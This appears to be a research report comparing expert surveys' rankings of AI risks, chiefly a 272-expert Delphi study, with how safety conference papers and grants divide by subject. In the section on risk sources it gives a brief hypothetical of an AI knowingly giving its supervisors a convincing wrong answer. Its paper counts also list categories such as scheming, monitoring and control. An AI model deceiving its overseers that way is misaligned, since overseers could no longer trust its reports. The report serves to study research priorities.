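# Do AI Risk Research Priorities Match What Experts Fear Most?

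## How a ranking of risks can be compared with a division of effort

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm in many ways, and researchers have to choose which harms to study. Universities, companies, governments and charitable funders each choose for themselves, so nobody plans the overall division of effort. One way to judge that division is to compare it with the dangers experts say they fear most.

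At first look, the ranking of risks and the division of research effort do not match. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 which three of 24 risks concerned them most over the next five years. Power concentration (labeled "power centralization" in the survey), in which a few people, firms or states gain control that others can no longer check, came second, with 23.5% of the panel choosing it. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026), working with Serena Oduro, used language models to sort the papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Of 2,182 safety papers, 28 (1.3%) were mainly about governance and policy, the part of safety research that most plainly concerns who controls AI.

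The 23.5% is a share of people and the 1.3% is a share of papers, so the difference between them doesn't by itself show that researchers neglect what experts fear. Silva's safety class also leaves out another 183 papers on governance and law, which are in a separate class for AI ethics. Any estimate of the gap depends on choices like these, starting with which dangers to list.

### Four sources of risk

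The coarsest list in common use sorts dangers by risk source, the kind of cause behind the harm. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm, as when a hacker uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. For instance, it might give its supervisors a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong. In an accident, a system fails or someone uses it unsafely, but neither hostile intent nor an unintended goal causes the harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. These examples come from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from very capable systems. The paper uses the term "mistakes" for what others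 call "accidents".

Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes competition, power, work or institutions, rather than from one faulty system or one bad actor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) use nuclear deterrence as an example in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. If AI let one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and might escalate first in a crisis. This could happen even if nobody misused the AI and it worked exactly as its makers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe class a risk as structural if changing one agent's behavior would not remove most of the danger, because the cause then lies in the situation.

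These sources overlap, and writers define them differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted any harm from a system behaving in unintended ways as an accident, which includes most of what people now call misalignment. Shah and colleagues call such harm misalignment if the system knows that it is acting against its developer's intent, and an accident if it does not. A study of AI agents that deceive their supervisors would therefore count as accident research under the older definition and misalignment research under the newer one. A single event can also have more than one source. The death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in 2018 was an accident with a structural cause. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake, under pressure to impress a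 new chief executive. If an AI system helps someone build a bioweapon, the risk involves both the system's dangerous capability and the person's misuse of it.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

A survey meant to rank particular dangers needs more than four sources. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks named in earlier lists and frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built it because those lists were inconsistent about which words referred to which problems. A later version, by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The 24 categories fall into seven domains.

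| Domain | Risk categories |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and scams |
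| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Power centralization; inequality and worse employment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

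Some of these clearly match one risk source. "AI pursuing its own goals" is misalignment, and competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems) is structural. False information is inadvertent by definition, while disinformation is deliberate. "Dangerous capabilities" doesn't match any single source, because its definition allows for harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or failure. The bioweapon case could go under that heading or under cyberattacks and weapons. Slattery and colleagues filed each such risk under the single most relevant heading.

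The repository also classifies risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. This does not readily link the 24 categories back to the four sources, because many entries are incomplete. In the edition with 1,612 entries, 31% of risks had no clear intent and 20% had no clear human or AI cause, because the original frameworks had not specified one.

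The number of entries under a heading shows only how often frameworks list that risk, not how dangerous it is or how much effort goes into it. Competitive dynamics, for example, accounts for about 1% of the entries in that edition.

### Asking about danger

Stated danger is how likely or how bad respondents say a risk is, not how bad it will prove to be. It depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

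The most direct way to survey experts about a harm is to name it and ask for its probability. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the research group AI Impacts gave each participant one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. One concerned future AI advances in general, another concerned human inability to control advanced systems, and the third set a limit of 100 years. Depending on the question, 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking in this way promotes the idea of an existential threat.

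Thresholds matter at least as much as wording. Saeri and colleagues also collected probabilities of catastrophe, which they define as starting at about 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. They compare their figures with those from a forecasting tournament that set the threshold at 800 million deaths. The two sets of probabilities are therefore for quite different events, though both use the word "catastrophic".

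To cover the whole range of outcomes, each expert on the panel spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues averaged the results into a severity score from 1 to 5. A score of 4 does not mean twice the harm of a score of 2, because the levels are very unevenly spaced. "Substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties, while "severe" runs up to a million deaths. Since no score can be more than five times another, shares computed from the scores would be much more even than the harms themselves. Experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know, so each average is based on ratings from between 34 and 163 people.

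Asking experts to pick their top three risks avoids that problem, since every expert sees every risk and has to choose. But the answers don't show how far apart the choices are, or which risk came fourth. The percentages also need converting before they can be compared with shares of papers. If every expert picks three risks, the percentages add up to 300%, so the 23.5% who chose power centralization account for only about 8% of all picks.

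A survey can also ask about risks with an open question instead of a list. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in mid-2024 and used both formats. On the list, 77% ticked misinformation, according to figures reported by Tech Brew (2025). When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 8.8% mentioned it. Part of that drop occurs because respondents can tick many boxes but have only one greatest worry. The rest may occur because a list prompts respondents, but the two figures alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

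Only 3% of the open answers put existential risk first, which O'Donovan and colleagues take as a corrective to the safety field's interest in long-term, speculative dangers. They also object that probability questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. Their objection to probability questions seems stronger, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance, as at least half the respondents to the 2023 survey did, and still worry most about misinformation. The 3% also depends on how the answers were coded by hand. "Alignment and control" was a separate code, with 4.0% of answers, and a worry about uncontrollable AI could plausibly have gone under either.

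A ranking of risks also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of a sample of US voters agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The year between the polls may explain some of the difference.

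### Counting effort

A category's share of effort is the fraction of papers, money or staff that goes to it. Papers are the easiest to count because they are public. Silva's method assigns each paper one class and one primary subject based on its title and abstract, so a paper relevant to two risks counts toward only one. The count covers the main tracks of conferences and excludes workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, where much policy research appears. Its definition of safety is deliberately narrow, centered on highly capable systems and catastrophic harm. Every paper counts equally, whether it took one student a month or a large team a year.

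Grant totals leave out work that companies fund from their own revenue, and the hours that professors on ordinary salaries give to subjects no funder chose. A staff count can include company employees if the companies disclose the numbers, but someone must then decide whether an engineer who hardens a model against attack before a product launch is doing safety research. Computing time is a fair measure of experiments on large models, but it would make governance research look negligible however much of it there was, because work in law and political science needs hardly any computing.

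Papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 reflect what researchers decided to work on some time earlier, whereas the expert panel was looking ahead to 2030. Part of any gap between them may also be due to delay.

### The gap ratio

With both quantities expressed as shares, the comparison is a single division:

gap ratio = share of effort ÷ share of stated danger

A risk with 20% of stated danger and 5% of effort has a gap ratio of 0.25, meaning it gets a quarter of the effort it would get if effort were divided in proportion to stated danger. Since each set of shares adds up to 100%, a ratio below 1 for one risk requires a ratio above 1 for at least one other. Doubling every budget would leave every ratio unchanged, so the ratios cannot show whether the field as a whole is too small.

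The result also depends on how risks are grouped into categories. Suppose a neighboring risk accounts for 10% of stated danger and receives 25% of effort, a ratio of 2.5. If it is merged with the first risk, the combined category has 30% of each, and the gap disappears although no one has done any more work. The result depends, too, on matching, the rule that assigns each category of research to the risks it is meant to reduce. Comparing power concentration with governance papers already relies on a debatable match, because a governance paper may just as well deal with bioweapons or accident reporting.

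A low ratio that remains after all this is not necessarily a mistake, though some risk managers would call it one. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organizations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allocate mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm. But a top-three vote is not an estimate of expected harm, and research is only one kind of mitigation. For example, a government might do more about power concentration through competition law than through research.

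What a ratio means also depends on who is doing the work. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because, they argue, these often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. They leave out accidents because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most of them. These are good reasons for one company to have a ratio near zero in both areas, but poor reasons for the whole world to have one. The ratio also doesn't account for tractability (how much of a problem additional work would solve) or neglectedness (how little work the problem already receives). Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel how tractable each risk was. A ratio far from 1 is therefore a reason to look for an explanation, and there may be a good one.

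People who have looked for a mismatch between research priorities and expert fears disagree about which risks are neglected, and about whether a mismatch is a fault at all. Some hold that catastrophic risks get too little published research despite their prominence in public debate. Others think the main shortfall is in research on power concentration and other structural risks, which work on a single model cannot fix. Critics of the safety field answer that harms already happening, such as discrimination by systems now in use, get less attention than speculative ones. Some reject the idea that effort should be proportional to the ranking of risks. They think it should go wherever additional work would achieve the most, even if that means doing little work on a risk that experts rank near the top.

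## Which AI risks experts rank highest

Most surveys about the dangers of AI ask about the technology as a whole. Saeri and colleagues had experts compare 24 separate risks on one scale, so their study is this report's main evidence for which risks experts rank highest. It identifies a group of leading risks fairly clearly, but the evidence for their order within that group is very weak.

### How the Delphi study worked

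The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds, see one another's answers and reasons between rounds, and may revise their own. In theory, anonymity keeps well-known experts from swaying the rest, and seeing others' reasons helps people who misread a definition correct themselves. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. After the first round, the experts saw charts of the panel's ratings along with unsigned comments and summaries of them, some written by a language model. The method doesn't require agreement, and at the end the experts still differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were.

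The 272 experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. Of those who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% (nine people) at companies that build the most advanced AI. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other panelists came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers report that the bank did not influence the analysis or results.

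The panel's main severity ratings cover the five years to 2030 and assume "business as usual", which MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, defines as organizations and governments keeping their existing practices and adding no measures specific to AI. (The experts also rated a scenario with practical countermeasures, and severity fell for every risk.)

Harm counts as "catastrophic", the highest level, if it meets any of ten thresholds. These include 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, and a worldwide loss of democracy or privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of them reached. The thresholds are not equally severe. Saeri and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a permanent authoritarian takeover of the world might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths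 than to 1 million.

The financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach. The researchers raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. Even $100 billion is not so remote, because the question allows losses to add up over five years. One panelist doubted that practical measures could keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years and count as a catastrophe, even with far fewer than a million deaths.

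### The most severe risks

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge of it | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
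| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The first- and fifth-ranked risks are only 0.05 points apart. Experts could have closed that gap by moving 5 of the 100 percentage points they assigned to the fifth risk up one level, such as from "substantial" to "severe".

The estimated chances of catastrophe are further apart, but all five intervals include the range from 16.9% to 18.1%. This overlap gives little reason to call dangerous capabilities a greater threat than power centralization, though it doesn't prove that the risks are equal. The intervals also reflect only how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, so they don't account for the possibility that the whole profession is too worried or too relaxed.

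The ranking is even less reliable because experts skipped the risks they didn't know, so each risk had a different set of raters. Saeri and colleagues note that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialize in. If those who study weapons are more anxious than those who study false information, weapons will score higher even if both risks are equally bad. Some risks also had few raters, and environmental harm had the fewest.

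Ranking risks by mean severity also gives a different order from ranking them by the chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the severity score averages over all five levels of harm, so the chance of catastrophe is only one part of it. For example, a risk with equal chances of substantial and severe harm, and no chance of any other level, scores 3.5. A risk with equal chances of minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm also scores 3.5, although it has a 25% chance of catastrophe and the first has none.

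Misalignment is not among the top five risks by severity, but its estimated chance of catastrophe under business as usual is about 17%. That is about the same as for competitive dynamics and higher than for false information. The 17% is calculated from the finding that practical countermeasures lowered the estimate by 8 points to 9%. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14–17% for competitive dynamics and governance failure, meaning regulation and oversight that can't keep up with AI. Competitive dynamics is at the upper end, which puts governance failure at about 14%.

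An average of 17% may not match any particular expert's estimate. In comments on misalignment, one expert predicted that AI systems would be able to carry out sustained attacks on critical infrastructure by 2030. Another argued that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from human values built into the model. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization than about risks such as cybercrime, where experts can draw on past cases.

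Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability, and they warn that catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so a single attack could count under two of them.

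No single source of risk dominates the top five. Competitive dynamics and power centralization are structural risks, weapons and cyberattacks are misuse, and false information is closest to an accident. Dangerous capabilities can also cause harm through misaligned systems, so the panel probably counted some of its worry about misalignment under dangerous capabilities rather than under misalignment itself.

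The panel also rated who should deal with each risk, and gave the most responsibility for nearly all of them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a company that slows down to invest in safety is at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. If the panel is right, technical research by developers is only part of what is needed.

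### The risks that concern experts most

These were the most common answers when the whole panel chose its top three concerns.

| Risk | Share of experts choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

The votes were widely spread, and nearly three-quarters of the experts left even the most popular choice off their list. Second and fifth place are 1.9 percentage points apart, or about five of the 272 experts. Even in a random sample of that size, a share of around 22% would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and this panel was not random.

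The order also depends on how the list divides the risks. Disinformation covers deliberate campaigns to manipulate public opinion, while loss of consensus reality means that people no longer share the same facts because AI feeds each of them what they already believe. Someone worried about AI's effect on politics could reasonably choose either. If the list had combined them, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen the merged category, depending on how many chose both. That could have put it well ahead of weapons and cyberattacks, unless the list also merged weapons with dangerous capabilities.

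Some votes for a category may also have been about risks that belong in another. One panelist listed three top concerns by number, including the one for weapons and cyberattacks, but gave as a reason phishing and voice-cloning scams, which fit the survey's separate category for fraud and scams. This was only one person, but it suggests that some votes for the leading category were about crimes far smaller than a bioweapon attack.

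Some risks rank very differently on the two lists. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came 8th by concern but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may be drawn to prominent risks outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity scale captures poorly. The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance, because none of the ten kinds of harm on the scale covers loneliness or weakened social ties.

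Competitive dynamics, by contrast, tied for the highest severity score but did not make the top five concerns. Peter Slattery, one of the study's researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", because companies or countries racing each other have less reason to be careful. The question about concerns asked which risks might cause harm, so an expert who feared that a race would lead to a cyberattack could have chosen the cyberattack and not the race.

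Three risks rank in the top five both when specialists rate severity and when the whole panel votes: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralization. The evidence that these three rank near the top is therefore stronger than the evidence for their order within the group.

### What other panels put first

A broader group of AI researchers raised different concerns in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that more than half of the respondents thought six scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Respondents didn't have to choose between scenarios, so the result shows how widely researchers share these worries, but not which one they would rank first.

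The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer to dividing future harm by cause. In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. It asked how likely it is that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

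The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transportation accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Cyberattacks also rank near the top in the Delphi study, but accidents rank much higher here. The low threshold probably explains much of this difference, since one airliner crash could kill 50 people. Misalignment is not listed as one of the five causes, although a misaligned system might cause a failure in infrastructure or a weapon. The institute ranks the causes but gives no probability for each, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the risk each one accounts for.

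It did ask for separate forecasts on two harms. The first was cybercrime, a form of misuse. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected that figure to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The second was authoritarian government, which is related to power concentration. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian. The median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040, but gave roughly a 25% chance of it rising to at least four if AI progress is rapid.

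These forecasts help show how much AI might affect each harm, which a ranking can't do. But the cybercrime forecast is in dollars and the authoritarianism forecast is in numbers of countries, so they don't show which of the two Forecasting Research Institute panelists consider the greater danger.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and universities such as Stanford. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, one that is partly hidden in the Delphi list. They fear a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than anyone else can respond.

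*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* lists power concentration and rapid progress out of public view among the concerns AI researchers raised most often.

The support for power concentration fits the Delphi result, but the interviews were about automated AI research and may have steered people toward related worries. The Delphi study has no category for automated research, which appears only as "AI development", one of eight examples in the definition of dangerous capabilities. A panelist who feared automated research most could have voted for dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics or power centralization, and readers could not tell why from the totals.

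The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, says the survey aimed to find out how they weigh the risks of AI, including loss of control, against the strategic need to deploy it. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership.

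That is a striking answer from former under secretaries and retired senior officers, but it combines how large they think the risk is with how much risk they would tolerate. Someone who sees a 1% risk and would tolerate 1% gives the same answer as someone who sees a 20% risk and would tolerate 20%. The result is therefore better evidence of whether these respondents find the present course acceptable than of how large they think the danger is. It also doesn't distinguish between causes of catastrophe.

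### Why the panels disagree

Some of the largest differences come from how harm is defined. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel put the chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2031 at no more than one in four. The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone at a similar 21.5%, although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Both figures are unlikely to be right if "catastrophe" mainly meant mass death. They are easier to reconcile if many Delphi panelists had in mind accumulated financial losses or damage to democracy, which a question about a single deadly or costly event would mostly not cover.

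The probabilities fall steeply when the threshold is much higher. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. For 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Changing the threshold can also change the order of the risks. Fraud could plausibly cost $100 billion, but it is hard to see how it would kill hundreds of millions of people, as an engineered pandemic might.

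Another part of the difference arises because Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. A few very high answers can raise a mean far above what a typical respondent believes. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean answer to the general question about extinction or loss of power was 16.2% and the median was 5%. If the Delphi answers were similarly skewed, the typical panelist's estimate would be well below the means in the table.

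Estimates can depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people at a Harvard event about this risk, using nearly the same question. Before the event began, their median answer was around 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. Much of the gap is probably because the attendees had chosen to come. But the wording was also slightly different, attendees chose from ranges instead of writing in a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

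The Delphi panel is less self-selected than that audience but more self-selected than the AI Impacts sample, which consisted of people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts also checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But publishing on machine learning doesn't make someone knowledgeable about bioweapons or competition law, so a general survey of AI researchers may represent the profession more fairly while assessing particular risks less accurately.

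Experts' employers may also affect how they rank risks. In the interviews on automated AI research, academics were more skeptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than researchers at the leading companies were. Almost half of the Delphi panel came from universities, and only nine people came from those companies. A panel with more company researchers might have rated dangerous capabilities even higher, but it might also have been less worried about the power of the companies that employed them.

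Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did, and they acknowledge that their own panelists have no record of accurate forecasting. But the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave the smaller harm event a higher probability than its experts did, 70% against 62%, so forecasters are not simply more optimistic about AI. The known difference concerns extreme outcomes. There are few past cases of these on which anyone could have built a good forecasting record, so the difference doesn't show that specialists exaggerate or that forecasters' estimates should be preferred.

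Another reason for caution about the order is that the Delphi study looked only as far as 2030, which favors risks that don't require major advances in technology. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel puts the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, if AI progress is rapid, at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Some Delphi panelists thought misalignment was implausible with current systems. They might rank it higher over 30 years, because the systems could be very different by then, but their view of false information might hardly change.

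Finally, a list limits what people can say. O'Donovan and colleagues found that far more researchers ticked misinformation on a list than named it when asked for their one greatest worry. The Delphi panel chose from 24 categories, of which six were socioeconomic or environmental and only one was misalignment. Dividing a broad area into more categories gives it more ways to attract votes but also splits those votes, so no single category may stand out. Adding up votes by domain would not fully solve this, because someone with three choices can vote for the same worry three times under different names.

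## How safety papers and grant money divide by subject

Researchers and funders mostly sort AI safety work by subject, such as governance or interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), rather than by danger. A subject may be relevant to several of the risks that the Delphi panel ranked, so it helps to know how much work each subject gets before matching subjects to risks. Conference papers and grants divide very differently by subject. The papers are better evidence because Silva applied one set of definitions to all of them, whereas public grant records mix payments with promises and annual budgets.

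### Sorting 69,290 papers

Of the 69,290 papers in Silva's count, 76.5% came from four machine learning conferences, 21.1% from three language-processing conferences, and 2.5% from three ethics conferences. A language model first classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose safety or ethics when unsure, because a second step could remove papers that didn't belong but couldn't recover ones the first step had dropped. The first step classified 3,172 papers as safety.

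A model from the same family then reread those abstracts with much longer instructions and scored how central safety was to each paper. A paper got 3 if safety was its primary goal, 2 if safety was one of two equal goals, and 1 if it was a side note. Silva removed the 990 papers that scored 1, which left 2,182. The model also gave each paper one main subject from a list of 19.

Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers. The 2024 and 2025 conferences account for 85% of the six-year total, so the shares below mostly describe those two years.

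| Subject | What it studies | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model works inside | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Ways to make a model misbehave, found by attacking it | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs designed to fool a model | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections around a model | 124 | 5.7% |
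| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work people can't easily check | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Tests for harmful, biased or unreliable output | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of idealized agents | 37 | 1.7% |
| Governance group | Policy, strategy, forecasting and AI welfare | 28 | 1.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from several AI systems interacting | 19 | 0.9% |
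| Monitoring | Watching a model for signs of trouble | 18 | 0.8% |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide their aims | 14 | 0.6% |
| Auditing | Checks by outside parties | 13 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests for abilities such as helping with weapons | 11 | 0.5% |
| Model organisms, control, biorisk | Deliberately flawed models built for study; limits on untrusted models; biological threats | 6 | 0.3% |

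The three largest subjects make up 72% of the papers. The governance group has 28 papers, or 1.3% of the total, but one of these is about AI welfare and six are about strategy and forecasting. Only the other 21 are specifically about policy and governance, which is just under 1% of safety papers.

Most of these labels describe a method rather than a danger. A red-teaming paper might test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, or whether it will insult someone. Either would count as one red-teaming paper.

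The mix has also changed. Interpretability and monitoring together fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacks, defenses, alignment training and testing rose from 18% to 60%. Silva describes this as a move from understanding models to attacking and constraining them, and links it to the spread of chatbots. The change in shares is real but easy to misread, because the 2020 figures cover only 34 papers. Agent foundations, for example, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, even though it went from six papers to about eight, because the rest of the field grew more than fortyfold.

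### How far to trust the count

Silva had a second model, from a different family, repeat both steps on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time about which papers to keep at the first step. At the second step, they agreed 85% of the time about whether the paper's main concern was central enough for it to stay in. That is less impressive than it sounds. Most papers passed the test, so two models could agree quite often by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

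κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For this test κ was only 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72% of papers, and that the models' actual agreement was a little less than halfway between 72% and 100%.

Kappa can understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, and Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that handles this better, was 0.79. One of the researchers read the abstracts of 34 papers on which the models disagreed about this test and agreed with the study's own model on 29. This is somewhat reassuring, although only one person did the checking, and nobody reviewed papers on which the models agreed, where both could have made the same mistake.

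The shares in the table depend less on this test than the total does. The models' classifications of papers into broad subject groups agreed well (κ = 0.83), so miscounting safety papers would distort the shares only if it affected some subjects much more than others. Even a fairly uneven error would leave governance with a small share. If the 990 papers that Silva removed included another 28 on governance, its share would rise from 1.3% to 2.5%.

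The definition of safety matters more. Silva compared the results with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who counted general work on robustness and uncertainty as safety. Silva matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety. Silva's first step classified only 27.3% of them as safety, 31.0% as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning. Under the broader definition, robustness would probably be one of the largest subjects, and governance would be a still smaller share of a larger total.

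Silva's rules also favor interpretability. They count a paper as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent information or reason, even if the model is a toy built for the experiment. Such a paper could be written out of scientific curiosity and still have a good chance of being placed in the largest category, if its abstract presents safety as a main goal.

A separate count of papers at three of the machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, gives similar results. It covers 2019 to mid-2026 and includes 2,328 safety papers, of which 28% were on interpretability, 20% on alignment training and 1.5% on governance, strategy and AI welfare combined. The two counts are not fully independent, because they used models from the same family and very similar lists of subjects. They also differ on some of the smallest categories, such as dangerous-capability evaluations,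 where this count found 55 papers and Silva found 11 at more conferences. The extra year may explain part of the difference, but it suggests that the exact numbers at the bottom of the table are unreliable.

### Work that never reaches these conferences

Silva left out the tracks that some conferences have for datasets and benchmarks, as well as "findings" papers, which language-processing conferences accept for a secondary volume. Researchers often publish new tests for AI models in benchmark tracks, so the count probably understates research on evaluations in particular.

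Preprints are a much larger omission. A search of preprints for phrases specific to AI safety found 3,813 in 2025, about three times the number of safety papers Silva counted for that year. Some of those are early versions of the same conference papers, and a phrase search selects different papers than a model reading abstracts does. Still, the main conferences clearly publish only part of the field's technical work. Companies also release research on their own websites, including some of Anthropic's best-known interpretability work, and many people who work on agent foundations or strategy publish on online forums.

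Governance research is probably undercounted the most, because much of it appears in law journals, books and think-tank briefings, while machine learning conferences mostly publish experiments. In Silva's count, 93.8% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, and only about 1% studied people. The 1.3% share for governance is good evidence that these conferences publish little governance research, but much weaker evidence that little of it exists. Including the governance papers from Silva's ethics category brings the total to only 211, which still leaves out the journals.

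### Grants by subject

A July 2026 compilation by one researcher sorts AI safety grants from 2005 to mid-2026 by subject. Its 79 entries total $763.6 million.

| Subject | Grants | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Field-building | $326.1 million | 42.7% |
| Evaluations | $96.7 million | 12.7% |
| Interpretability | $1.04 million | 0.1% |
| All other subjects | $256.2 million | 33.5% |
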